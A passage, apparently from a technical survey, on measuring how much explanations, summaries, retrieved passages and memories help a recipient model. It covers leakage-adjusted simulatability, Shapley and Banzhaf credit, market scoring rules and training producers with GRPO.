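Withholding does not remove every false gain. Another student, a BiLSTM (an older and simpler kind of network), agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time after multitask training on 4,000 reviews without highlights, and 78.1% with the attention-based ones. But it also reached 77.4% with the useless code and 75.8% with randomly chosen words, so most of the 7-point gain did not depend on good highlights. Random highlights, a sham artefact, are therefore a better baseline here than no highlights. The attention-based highlights gained 2.3 points over random ones with 4,000 reviews and 1.9 with 8,000, compared with 7.0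 and 3.2 over no highlights.

### The student and the number of examples

The score also depends on how the student learns and how much data it has. Pruthi and colleagues showed this with reviews that people, rather than a model, had labelled and highlighted. The table gives the student's percentage agreement with those labels, with the gain from the highlights in brackets.

| Training reviews | No highlights | Attention regularisation | Multitask learning |
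|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 81.5 (+6.0) | 75.2 (−0.3) |
| 900 | 79.0 | 83.1 (+4.1) | 80.0 (+1.0) |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 84.0 (+2.9) | 82.5 (+1.4) |

With 600 reviews, the same highlights raised the student's score by 6 points or not at all, depending on the training method. Under attention regularisation, 600 reviews with highlights taught the student about as much as 1,200 without, and the gain shrank as the student learned more from the labels alone. In a question-answering version with a model as the teacher, the gain fell from 7.9 points with 250 examples to 2.9 with 4,000, and disappeared with 16,000.

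The test's ranking of explanation methods is more stable than the size of the gains, but it also varies. Pruthi and colleagues compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.95 when they changed only the settings of one kind of student, and 0.52 across different students and training methods. They recommend averaging over several students, training methods and amounts of data.

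### Explanations that give away the answer

Many explanations are written for someone who will read them while looking at the case they explain. Testing them that way brings back the problem of copying, because the explanation can give away the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied written explanations for multiple-choice common-sense questions and for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the answer to a question is that marathon runners are prone to exhaustion, for example, the explanation will probably mention exhaustion. A language model given only the human explanation could pick the answer about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence task, so discarding every explanation that leaks the answer would leave very few.

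Hase and colleagues tried to adjust for leakage instead. They trained a recipient to predict another model's answers from the question, the explanation or both. In each case, the explanation gains 1 if the recipient is right with it and wrong without it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the recipient can get the answer from the explanation alone. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight:

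LAS = ½ × (mean gain from leaking explanations + mean gain from non-leaking explanations)

The adjustment can reverse which explanations score higher. On the common-sense questions, the recipient was right 92.3% of the time with explanations from one of the models and 90.1% with human explanations. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points (±4.0) and the human ones scored 14.7 (±3.8).

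The equal weighting has its own problems. If 97% of explanations leak, each non-leaking one counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be misleadingly high if all but one do. That one explanation would account for half the score, so a lucky success on it would add 50 points.

Copying can still earn points within the leaking group. A recipient that repeats the leaked answer gains a point on every question it would otherwise get wrong, so that group's half of the score may mostly reflect how hard the questions are. Evaluators who use the adjustment should therefore report the share of explanations that leak and the mean gain in each group.

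### A score based on probabilities

Counting correct predictions ignores changes in the recipient's confidence. If the recipient assigns probabilities to answers, the experimenter can measure how much the artefact raises the probability of the answer that actually occurred:

L(a) = log₂ p(y | x, a) − log₂ p(y | x)

Here x is the question, a is the artefact and y is the answer the recipient should predict. In a simulation test, y is the other model's answer, and in an ordinary task it is the correct answer. Suppose the recipient gives y a probability of 0.2 without the explanation and 0.5 with it. The explanation multiplies the probability by 2.5, so its score is log₂(0.5/0.2), or about 1.32 bits. Doubling the probability would score one bit.

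The score depends on the ratio of the probabilities, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 scores 1.32 bits, the same as a rise from 0.2 to 0.5. A rise from 0.65 to 0.95 is also 30 percentage points, but it scores only 0.55 bits. Losses have no limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. If an artefact cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.001, it loses about 9 bits, enough to cancel six gains of 1.32 bits.

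This score takes little compute, because the recipient doesn't have to generate answers many times. The experimenter feeds it the known answer and adds up the log-probabilities it gives the tokens. The main drawback is inflexibility. The score needs access to the recipient's probabilities and one fixed target text, so an artefact that leads the recipient to a correct answer in different words may get no credit. The probabilities may also be a poor guide to how often the recipient is right, which is why Hase and colleagues used correct and incorrect predictions instead. The score also doesn't prevent copying. In the example, an explanation that just states the answer could earn up to 2.32 bits by raising the answer's probability from 0.2 to 1.

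### Usable information

The average of this score has a close relative in information theory. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer with limited abilities. Write V for the set of prediction methods that the observer can use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve:

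H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y | x)]

The *usable information* in X about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y without X and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty with X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary Shannon information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between Shannon information and usable information with encrypted messages. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But it gives almost no usable information to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information without adding any Shannon information.

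An explanation can help a recipient in the same way. An explanation worked out from the question alone adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who could have done the same work, but it gives a weaker recipient the relevant facts in a form that recipient can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines *usable conditional information* as what one variable adds beyond another for a given set of predictors, which here is what the explanation adds beyond the question.

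Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is never negative, but the proof assumes that the observer can ignore the input X when it doesn't help. A language model may not be able to do this, so its average score can fall below zero. Scores for individual cases can be negative even when the average is positive. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative score to mean that the model would do better by ignoring the input.

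### Summaries

Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, score a summary by how well it helps a language model fill in missing words from the original document. They use BERT, which learned to fill in missing words during its initial training. They hide about one word in six at a time, skipping words of fewer than four letters, until every eligible word has been hidden. BERT guesses the hidden words once with the summary in front of each sentence, and once with a row of full stops as long as the summary in its place. The BLANC score is BERT's accuracy with the summary minus its accuracy with the full stops.

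Suppose a model guesses 1,000 hidden words. If the summary corrects 150 wrong guesses and makes 30 right ones wrong, the score is (150 − 30)/1,000, or 0.12. Typical scores range from 0 for a useless summary to about 0.3.

As a control, Vasilyev and colleagues compared real summaries with ones built from random sentences of the same document, and the real summaries almost always scored higher. For this check, they never gave BERT a copy of the sentence it was filling in, since that would have contained the missing words.

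In another version, BERT trains on the summary and then fills in the document without it. This resembles the teacher–student test, but BERT can still copy, because it completes the same document that the summary came from. If the summary contains a sentence copied from the document, BERT could memorise it during training and reproduce it later. The teacher–student test therefore needs new cases as well as withheld explanations, and Pruthi and colleagues did test their students on new reviews.

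Vasilyev and colleagues also had ten people rate 555 summaries. BLANC agreed with the average rating at least as well as about three of the ten raters agreed with the others. ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, did about as well, but BLANC needs no human-written summary. *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020) reports settings that make BLANC about as sensitive as a human rater to almost all the qualities the paper considered. However, a summary can help BERT fill in words without helping it understand the document. For example, a summary that swaps the winner and loser of a match would still help BERT guess both names.

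### Comparing the tests on the same explanations

An explanation can help a model that reads it during the test without teaching a student anything lasting. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two effects in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Hong and Roth formed 1,204 pairs, each with a starter question and a follow-up question about the same passage.

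In the judge test, GPT-5-mini saw the target model's answer to the starter question, with or without an explanation of that answer, and predicted the target model's answer to the follow-up. In the teacher–student test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the target model's answers, with or without the explanations, and then answered the follow-up questions without seeing any explanation.

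Some explanations gave the sentence or word in the passage that had most influenced the answer, according to an attribution method. The target model wrote the others, either by reasoning step by step before answering (a *chain of thought*) or by justifying its answer afterwards. The table shows the gain in exact matches, in percentage points, for two of the models.

| Explanation | Llama, judge | Llama, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
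|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |
| Influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Justification afterwards | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten by a model | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

Chains of thought helped in both tests. Quoted sentences helped the judge a great deal but did not help the student. The same was true for Qwen, where they added 14.7 points with the judge and 0.2 with the student.

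The set-up may explain much of this disagreement. Hong and Roth say the judge receives the full input, but the prompts in their appendix include only the questions, the starter answer and the explanation, without the passage. If the judge never saw the passage, a quoted sentence could help by revealing part of it, while the student already had the passage and would learn nothing new from the quotation. The choice of sentence still mattered, because random sentences raised the judge's score for Llama by only 4.5 points. Giving the judge the passage in both conditions would show how much of the remaining gain comes from knowing which sentence influenced the model.

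Hong and Roth also calculated rank correlations between the gains in the two tests. The correlation was most strongly positive for chains of thought, and weak or negative for the attributions in fixed templates. But each correlation uses only six pairs of numbers, from three models and two closely related measures of accuracy, so the gains themselves are better evidence that the tests give conflicting results for quoted sentences.

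Even the chains of thought conveyed little information specific to the target model. When the judge read a different model's chain of thought, its predictions still improved by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.5 when it read the target model's own. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the passage and the questions. Only about 2 points came from information specific to the target model, which is what an explanation of that model should provide. Another model's explanation is a useful control for any test of this kind.

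The gains also depend on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, the gain for Llama from chains of thought fell from 24.0 points to 17.9, and the gain from quoted sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9.

### Do the explanations help people?

An explanation that helps one model predict another might not help a person. Highlights that adjust a student model's attention could be meaningless to a human reader, and people may miss a pattern that a model finds after thousands of examples.

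Pruthi and colleagues tried their test on 30 crowdworkers. Each person read 40 film reviews with the teacher's labels and highlights, then guessed its labels for 20 new reviews without highlights. The teacher had got half of the reviews wrong, so people could not succeed just by judging the reviews themselves. Average accuracy was 69% after attention-based highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant.

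These results don't show that the explanations helped people, but the study was too small to check the ranking from the model students. With about ten people per group and 20 guesses each, the margin of error for a difference between groups is at least 9 points. In the student test with 1,000 reviews, attention beat LIME by only 2.6 points.

Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowdworkers and found little relation between the ratings and how much the explanations improved the recipient's accuracy. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. When three of the researchers did the recipient's task themselves on 600 cases, their accuracy gains had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the model's.

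In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) tuned highlights to help a student model predict a teacher model's outputs. The tuned highlights also matched the words people had marked in film reviews better than untuned ones did. This suggests that highlights that help a model can also look sensible to people, but it isn't evidence that they help people predict the teacher.

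*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that model recipients can predict human results. They trained a model to answer a practical question from the same information that a person would see, then gave the task to groups of 20 crowdworkers. One task was to say whether another model's output would rise if a certain input rose. A second was to detect whether missing values in that model's training data had been filled in with a particular error. The methods SHAP, GAM and LIME score how much each input contributes to a prediction. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the largest amount of data for the trained model.

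| Task | Explanation | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising an input | None | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| Effect of raising an input | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| Effect of raising an input | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| Effect of raising an input | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| Error in the training data | None | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |
| Error in the training data | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
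| Error in the training data | GAM | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |

The large differences between explanations also appeared when people were tested. Only LIME clearly helped people judge the effect of raising an input, and only SHAP and GAM helped them detect the data error. The sizes of the differences did not match, since people scored far below the trained model even with the best explanations. Smaller differences in the trained model's accuracy are a less reliable guide to what helps people. LIME raised the trained model's accuracy on the data error by 8.6 points, but the difference for people was not statistically significant.

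Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using trained models to decide which explanations to include in a human study, not to replace the study. This screening could reject an explanation that people would find useful, because people have background knowledge that the trained model lacks. It could also approve an explanation that people can't follow, but the human study would catch that mistake.

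## Dividing credit among several artefacts

A recipient often has several artefacts at once, such as ten search results or a folder of skill files. Running it with and without the set measures the uplift of the set, but not how much each artefact contributed.

Suppose an agent retrieves two documents with the same content. It scores 0.4 with neither document and 0.7 with either or both. *Leave-one-out* credit is the drop in score when one document is removed. Each document gets 0, because the agent can still read the other. Adding each document on its own to a prompt with neither gives each a credit of 0.3. The pair raises the score by 0.3, so the first method's total of 0 is too low and the second's total of 0.6 is too high.

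The errors reverse when each document contains half of a procedure. If the agent scores 0.4 with one document or none, and 0.8 with both, leave-one-out credits each document with 0.4, which adds up to twice the actual gain. Adding one at a time credits each with 0.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two pieces of information *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and the commuter needs both readings to know whether they are.

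Leave-one-out is useful for finding what the owner would lose by deleting one document and keeping the rest, and adding one at a time is useful for choosing a document when the recipient can have only one. But an owner who deletes every document with a leave-one-out credit of zero could delete both copies of something useful. Neither of these simple methods divides a reward into shares that add up to the total.

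### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The *Shapley value* divides the total improvement among the artefacts. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) describes it as an average over orders. An artefact's value is the improvement it makes when it joins the ones before it, averaged over every possible order. A duplicate comes before its copy in half the orders, where it adds 0.3, and after it in the other half, where it adds nothing, so its value is 0.15. Half a procedure adds nothing when it comes before the other half and 0.4 when it comes after, so its value is 0.2.

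| Credit to each document | Remove one | Add one | Shapley | Gain from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Two halves of a procedure | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Write v(S) for the recipient's score with the set of artefacts S, and |S| for the number of artefacts in S. With n artefacts, the Shapley value of artefact i is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

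The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the artefacts in S come before i. The *Banzhaf value* gives every set the same weight instead:

βᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal for two artefacts but can differ for three or more. If three copies of the same document contribute 0.3 together, and any one of them would contribute 0.3 alone, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. Each has a Banzhaf value of 0.075, because a copy helps only when both others are absent, which is one of four cases. The Banzhaf values add up to 0.225 rather than 0.3, so the Banzhaf value is better suited to ranking artefacts than to splitting a fixed payment.

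The Banzhaf value's advantage over the Shapley value is lower error. With four artefacts, the Shapley value puts half of its weight on two comparisons, adding the artefact to nothing and adding it to all three others. The Banzhaf value weights all eight comparisons equally. If the scores have independent errors of the same size, the Shapley estimate has a standard error about 15% larger.

Both values need a score for every subset, and n artefacts have 2ⁿ subsets, so four artefacts need 16 conditions and ten need 1,024. With 87 tasks and three runs per task, as in SkillsBench, ten artefacts would take 267,264 runs, compared with 2,871 for leave-one-out. An evaluator can instead estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes another shortcut, which is to remove random subsets and fit a simple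 linear model to the results. Removing artefacts together can reveal duplicates that leave-one-out misses.

The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one artefact. Suppose two producers submit the same document and each receives a credit of 0.15. If one of them submits a second copy, each of the three copies receives 0.1, and that producer's total rises to 0.2. Treating everything from one producer as a single unit removes this advantage, as long as the evaluator knows who made what.

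### Payment in order of arrival

Some artefacts, such as files that producers add to a store over several months, arrive in a natural order. The evaluator can then credit each new artefact with the improvement it adds to the existing store, which requires only one new condition per arrival.

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, introduced a payment scheme of this kind for forecasters, the *market scoring rule*. A sponsor publishes a starting forecast, and anyone can replace the current forecast with their own. Once the outcome is known, the person who made forecast number t receives

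s(forecast t) − s(forecast t − 1)

Here s is a scoring rule that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they believe. They can't change the previous forecast's score, so reporting honestly also maximises the expected difference between the two scores, at least for someone who reports only once. The payment is negative if the new forecast scores worse than the old one, so Hanson has forecasters deposit enough to cover a loss. With a logarithmic rule, the payment is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, as in the probability-based score for explanations.

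Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the sponsor pays only the last forecast's score minus the first's, however many people took part. Credit assigned in order of arrival likewise adds up to the uplift of the whole store.

Conitzer's example has three forecasters. A and B have the same information, and C has different information. Either piece raises the probability of an event to 0.7, and both together raise it to 0.9. If the starting probability is 0.5 and the event happens, a logarithmic rule in base 2 gives these payments:

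| Forecaster | Each paid separately | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.363 | 0.222 |
| B | 0.485 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 |
| C | 0.485 | 0.363 | 0.485 | 0.404 |
| Total | 1.456 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

Paying each forecaster separately means A and B are both paid for the same information, and C, who duplicates no one, earns no more than either of them. Paying them in the order they report avoids the double payment, but then B earns nothing only because A reported first.

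Forecasters therefore have a reason to choose when they report. Chen and Waggoner prove that, under a strict definition of substitutes, forecasters whose information is substitutable rush to report in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Forecasters whose information is complementary wait as long as possible. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) includes a case in which Alice can report first and third and Bob reports second. There is an equilibrium in which Alice reveals her information at once if hers and Bob's are substitutable, and one in which she waits until after Bob if they are complementary.

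When the two documents are copies, the first to arrive earns 0.3 and the second earns nothing, so both producers want to be first. When the artefacts are halves of a procedure, the first to arrive earns nothing and the second earns 0.4, so both producers want to wait, and the recipient has neither half in the meantime. An evaluator can prevent this by collecting all the artefacts before scoring them in a random order. Each artefact's expected credit is then its Shapley value.

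### Deleting one document from a search

Documents can also affect which documents an agent finds next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search finds a passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. A model that reads only this passage can't answer. But the agent puts Lingle's name into its next query and finds a passage that gives her party.

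Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested how often the usual one-step measure of usefulness misses this kind of value. They sampled 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. The agent, running Qwen2.5-7B, could make up to four searches and read up to ten new passages after each. For every passage it read, they did the following:

1. They deleted the passage from the search results and kept everything up to that point unchanged.
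2. They let the agent continue from there to a new answer.
3. They compared the original run with the new one on three measures: the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, how highly the next query ranked the passages needed for the question, and the number of turns.
4. They combined the three differences into one replay score, which is higher if deleting the passage made things worse.

For the one-step measure, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had a model answer the question once with only that passage and once with no passage, then took the difference in word overlap. They left out 74 runs that ended after one turn, because a passage in those runs had no later step to affect. The remaining runs gave 23,322 observations. The rank correlation between the replay score and the one-step measure was −0.026.

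| Share of observations | Helped the agent | Did not help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a model reading it alone | 1.12% | 2.18% |
| Did not help a model reading it alone | 35.72% | 60.98% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the 35.72% *bridge evidence* and attribute its value to the names it supplies for the next search. To test this, they looked for names that were more common in the relevant passages than in the irrelevant ones. These names appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages.

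This only partly supports the explanation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe no step that excludes names already in the question, which an agent might search for anyway. They also expected useful names from bridge documents to appear in the next query more often than those from documents that were helpful on both measures. The rates were 5.1% and 6.2% respectively, but the order reversed under a looser matching rule, so they call this result inconclusive.

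The two measures could also disagree even if the next query didn't change. The one-step measure adds a passage when no others are present, while the replay removes it from a set of up to ten, with earlier results still in the context. The two-document examples show that adding favours duplicates and removing favours complements. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage, so complements are likely to be common. To isolate the effect on later searches, the experimenters could measure how much each passage helps a model that has the agent's other passages but can't search again.

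### How far the result depends on the score

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rescaled each of the three differences so that its lowest observed value became 0 and its highest became 1, then added them with equal weights. The answer difference ranged from −1 to 1, and the difference in turns ranged from −2 to 3. A change from a completely wrong answer to a perfect one therefore moves the score by 0.5, and each turn moves it by 0.2. Suppose that deleting a passage corrects the answer but adds three turns, and the next query is equally good. The replay score rises by 0.6 for the turns the passage saved and falls by 0.5 for the wrong answer, so the passage counts as helpful even though it caused the error. The weight on each turn also depends on the most extreme runs in the sample.

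The three parts tend to offset each other. Their published standard deviations and that of the total imply an average correlation of about −0.14 between the parts. The one-step measure could therefore be related to one part in a way that doesn't show up in the total. The most informative check would be to correlate the one-step measure with the change in the answer alone, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not report this correlation.

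The one-step measure hardly varies. Only 3.3% of observations had a positive value, and the average word overlap was 0.017 with a passage and 0.012 without one. If all the others had tied at zero, the rank correlation could not have exceeded about 0.31, even if the helpful passages had received the highest replay scores. This skew also makes the share of bridge evidence less surprising. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that if the two measures were independent, 35.63% of observations would fall into that group, almost exactly the observed share.

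The ties are not the only reason for the lack of a relationship. Of the 770 observations in which the passage helped a model reading it alone, 34.0% had a replay score above the point of no effect, compared with 36.9% of the rest. A second check replaced the one-step measure with two standard relevance scores from the search system. Passages with two high scores helped the agent 36.7% of the time, and passages with two low scores helped 37.3% of the time. This check does not depend on the weak reader, but it excludes the 59% of observations where the two scores did not clearly agree, and it uses the same replay score.

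The experiment also needs controls for effects unrelated to the deleted passage's content. Any change to the prompt can change the steps an agent takes, and the result may be better or worse by chance. The average replay score was 1.391, slightly below the 1.4 that represents no effect, and deleting a passage improved the answer's word overlap by about 0.02 on average. An evaluator could replay the search with nothing deleted, and again with an obviously irrelevant passage deleted, to see how often the outcome changes anyway. Without these controls, the experiment shows that the one-step measure did not predict this replay score for this agent, but it does not establish that the agent needed a third of the passages it read.

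Replay is also harder outside a fixed collection of documents. Liu and Li note that if an agent has changed an external service or taken an irreversible action, the text of the earlier steps is not enough to restore the starting point.

### Eight drafts for four memories

Leave-one-out tests each artefact in only one context, with all the others present. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) tested memories in several combinations. Its agent manages an investment portfolio and retrieves four memories, such as lessons from earlier trades, on each decision date.

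Many such agents credit a memory with the outcome of the decisions that used it, so a memory that the agent happens to retrieve before a rally gets credit for the rally. Wu and colleagues found that this credit had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the return from holding every asset in equal amounts. Its correlation with the memory's measured contribution was between −0.03 and 0.11.

In MemTrial, the agent writes several drafts of the same decision, each with a different set of memories. Every draft faces the same market moves, so their shared effect cancels out when the drafts are compared. Testing every combination of four memories would take 16 drafts, but Wu and colleagues used only the eight combinations with an even number of memories: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each memory appears in four drafts, and its contribution is the average result of those four minus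 the average of the other four. This difference estimates the memory's Banzhaf value, which they chose because it is less sensitive to noise.

The shortcut can credit one memory with an effect that the other three produce only in combination. Call the memories A, B, C and D. Suppose B, C and D together raise the result by 0.4, any smaller group of them does nothing, and A is useless. The only one of the eight drafts that contains B, C and D also contains A. The drafts with A therefore average 0.1 more than those without it, and A receives the same credit as B, C and D each do. With all 16 drafts, A would receive 0.

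Wu and colleagues ran all 16 combinations on two of their benchmarks to check how much this matters. The eight-draft estimates correlated with the full ones at 0.76 to 0.86. The mixing of effects added 13% to 17% to the variance from noise. Halving the number of drafts mattered more, because it doubles that variance.

An estimate of a memory's past contribution is useful only if it predicts the memory's future contribution. Before relying on its estimates, MemTrial checks whether they have predicted the contributions measured on later dates. The experimenters tested the estimates in a partly simulated market where they had set the quality of each memory. After ten years of monthly decisions with memories of moderate influence, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true quality, compared with 0.08 for credit based on outcomes.

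On real markets they rarely passed the check. In InvestorBench, a test of daily trading, the memories detectably changed the result on about 85% of days, but contributions on past days did not predict those on later days. This may be because a memory that encourages the agent to buy shares helps in a rising market and hurts in a falling one. Comparing drafts from the same date removes the market's effect on the whole portfolio, but not its effect on the changes the memory causes.

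When the check fails, MemTrial stays close to a portfolio that holds equal amounts of every asset. On PortBench and InvestorBench, this kept it within 2.2% of that portfolio's result, while the best competing method that learned from experience fell 15% to 38% behind. When Wu and colleagues gave the competing methods the same fallback, they came within 1% of MemTrial, so its advantage on those benchmarks came from the fallback rather than from dividing credit better.

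### A store with many producers

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) used measured contributions to decide which artefacts to retrieve from a shared store. About 35 producers filled the store with records of successful attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld or website tasks in WebArena. The records were split into five-step pieces. When one of 34 recipients asked for help, the system looked for pieces that began in a similar situation and showed the recipient what the producer did next.

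Similar situations don't guarantee useful advice, so Kim and colleagues trained a *ranker*, a small model that orders the retrieved pieces by how much they are likely to help. They created its training labels in four steps:

1. An agent attempted a training task without help, and they recorded its score.
2. They returned to a random point in that attempt and retrieved 20 pieces from the store.
3. The agent continued from that point five times, each time with a different piece, chosen from ranks 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20.
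4. Each piece's label was the score with it minus the score of the original attempt.

This gave 3,550 labels for ALFWorld and 290 for WebArena. The ranker learned to predict them from 44 features, including the producer's benchmark scores, the recipient's identity and the similarity of the two situations.

On ALFWorld, recipients completed 47.1% of the test tasks without the store, 55.1% when the system chose the most similar piece, and 64.3% with the best of three rankers. The average number of steps fell from 11.8 to 10.3. On WebArena, the store raised the success rate from 18.2% to 20.5%, or two more of the 88 test tasks, and none of the rankers raised it further. The WebArena ranker had less than a tenth as many labels, which may be part of the reason.

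Each label depends on a single original attempt, so it is subject to sampling error. If that attempt succeeded by luck, no piece can receive a positive label. However, the five pieces tested at the same point share the same original score, so that score doesn't affect their order. The best ranker on ALFWorld learned from comparisons between pairs of pieces, so this error should affect it less. Testing pieces one at a time also suits this system, because the recipient receives only one piece per request. If it received several, the labels would overvalue near-duplicates, just as adding one document at a time did.

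The labels show which pieces to retrieve, but not how to divide credit among the producers. Three producers supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld store. The other 31 supplied only 1.4% of it, but 31.8% of the pieces that recipients received, or 40.7% with the best ranker. Kim and colleagues conclude that credit should depend on how often recipients retrieve a producer's work and how much it helps, not on how much the producer contributes. They leave the question of how producers fare to future work.

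Counting retrievals can overstate a producer's contribution, because the system might have found an equally good piece from someone else. An evaluator could remove one producer's work at a time and rerun the recipients, but if the three largest producers solved many of the same tasks, each might receive almost no credit. Calculating exact Shapley values for 34 producers would require more than 17 billion versions of the store. An evaluator could feasibly estimate them by adding producers to the store in a random sample of orders. This would also show which producers' work is interchangeable, because their credit would fall sharply when they were added later.

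## Training teachers and critics on a recipient's success

Measured uplift can also serve as the reward for training a producer.

### The training loop

For the spreadsheet checklist, one round of training would have four steps:

1. The producer receives a repair task and writes several different checklists for it.
2. A frozen recipient attempts the task with each checklist, once or several times.
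3. A verifier scores the attempts, and the score becomes that checklist's reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the producer's weights, so that checklists like the better ones become more likely and checklists like the worse ones less likely.

The producer then moves on to the next task. The recipient's weights don't change, so it can't improve on its own and inflate the rewards. The recipient can also be a commercial model whose weights the developer can't access.

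A common algorithm for the fourth step is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. It compares each artefact only with the others in its group. The *advantage* of artefact i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the recipient's pass rates with four checklists are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and standard deviation is 0.224.

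| Checklist | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens in C and D and lowers the probability of those in A and B, with three times as much weight on D as on C. A separate penalty usually keeps the producer close to an earlier version of itself.

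The training loop doesn't require a run without a checklist. Subtracting the recipient's unaided score from all four rewards wouldn't change their differences or standard deviation, so the advantages would stay the same. But if all four checklists lower the recipient's score, the least harmful one still gets a positive advantage. The developer therefore needs a run without a checklist to find out whether the trained producer helps.

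Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give exactly the same four advantages as the rewards in the table. If the small differences are due to luck, the producer gets a full-sized update in a random direction. Running the recipient several times per checklist reduces this problem but takes more compute.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the producer learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. If each of eight artefacts gives the recipient a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts will fail about 66% of the time.

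### Teaching by choosing examples

The teacher in an early version of this loop chose training examples instead of writing anything. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach*, trained neural networks to classify images and film reviews. The examples arrived in small random batches, and the teacher decided which ones in each batch the student would train on. The teacher received one reward per training run:

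reward = −log(i/T)

Here i is the index of the first batch after which the student's accuracy on held-out data passed a set threshold, and T is the maximum number of batches. If T is 10,000, the teacher's reward is 0.69 when the student passes the threshold at batch 5,000 and 1.39 when it passes at batch 2,500.

On handwritten digits, a student needed about 45% as much data to reach 96% accuracy with a trained teacher as without one. As a control, Fan and colleagues discarded the same share of examples at random, which worked less well. A teacher trained with a simple network on digits also sped up the training of a much deeper network on small colour photographs. Another teacher, rewarded for its student's accuracy after a fixed amount of training, raised the student's final accuracy on film reviews from 88.54% to 89.46%.

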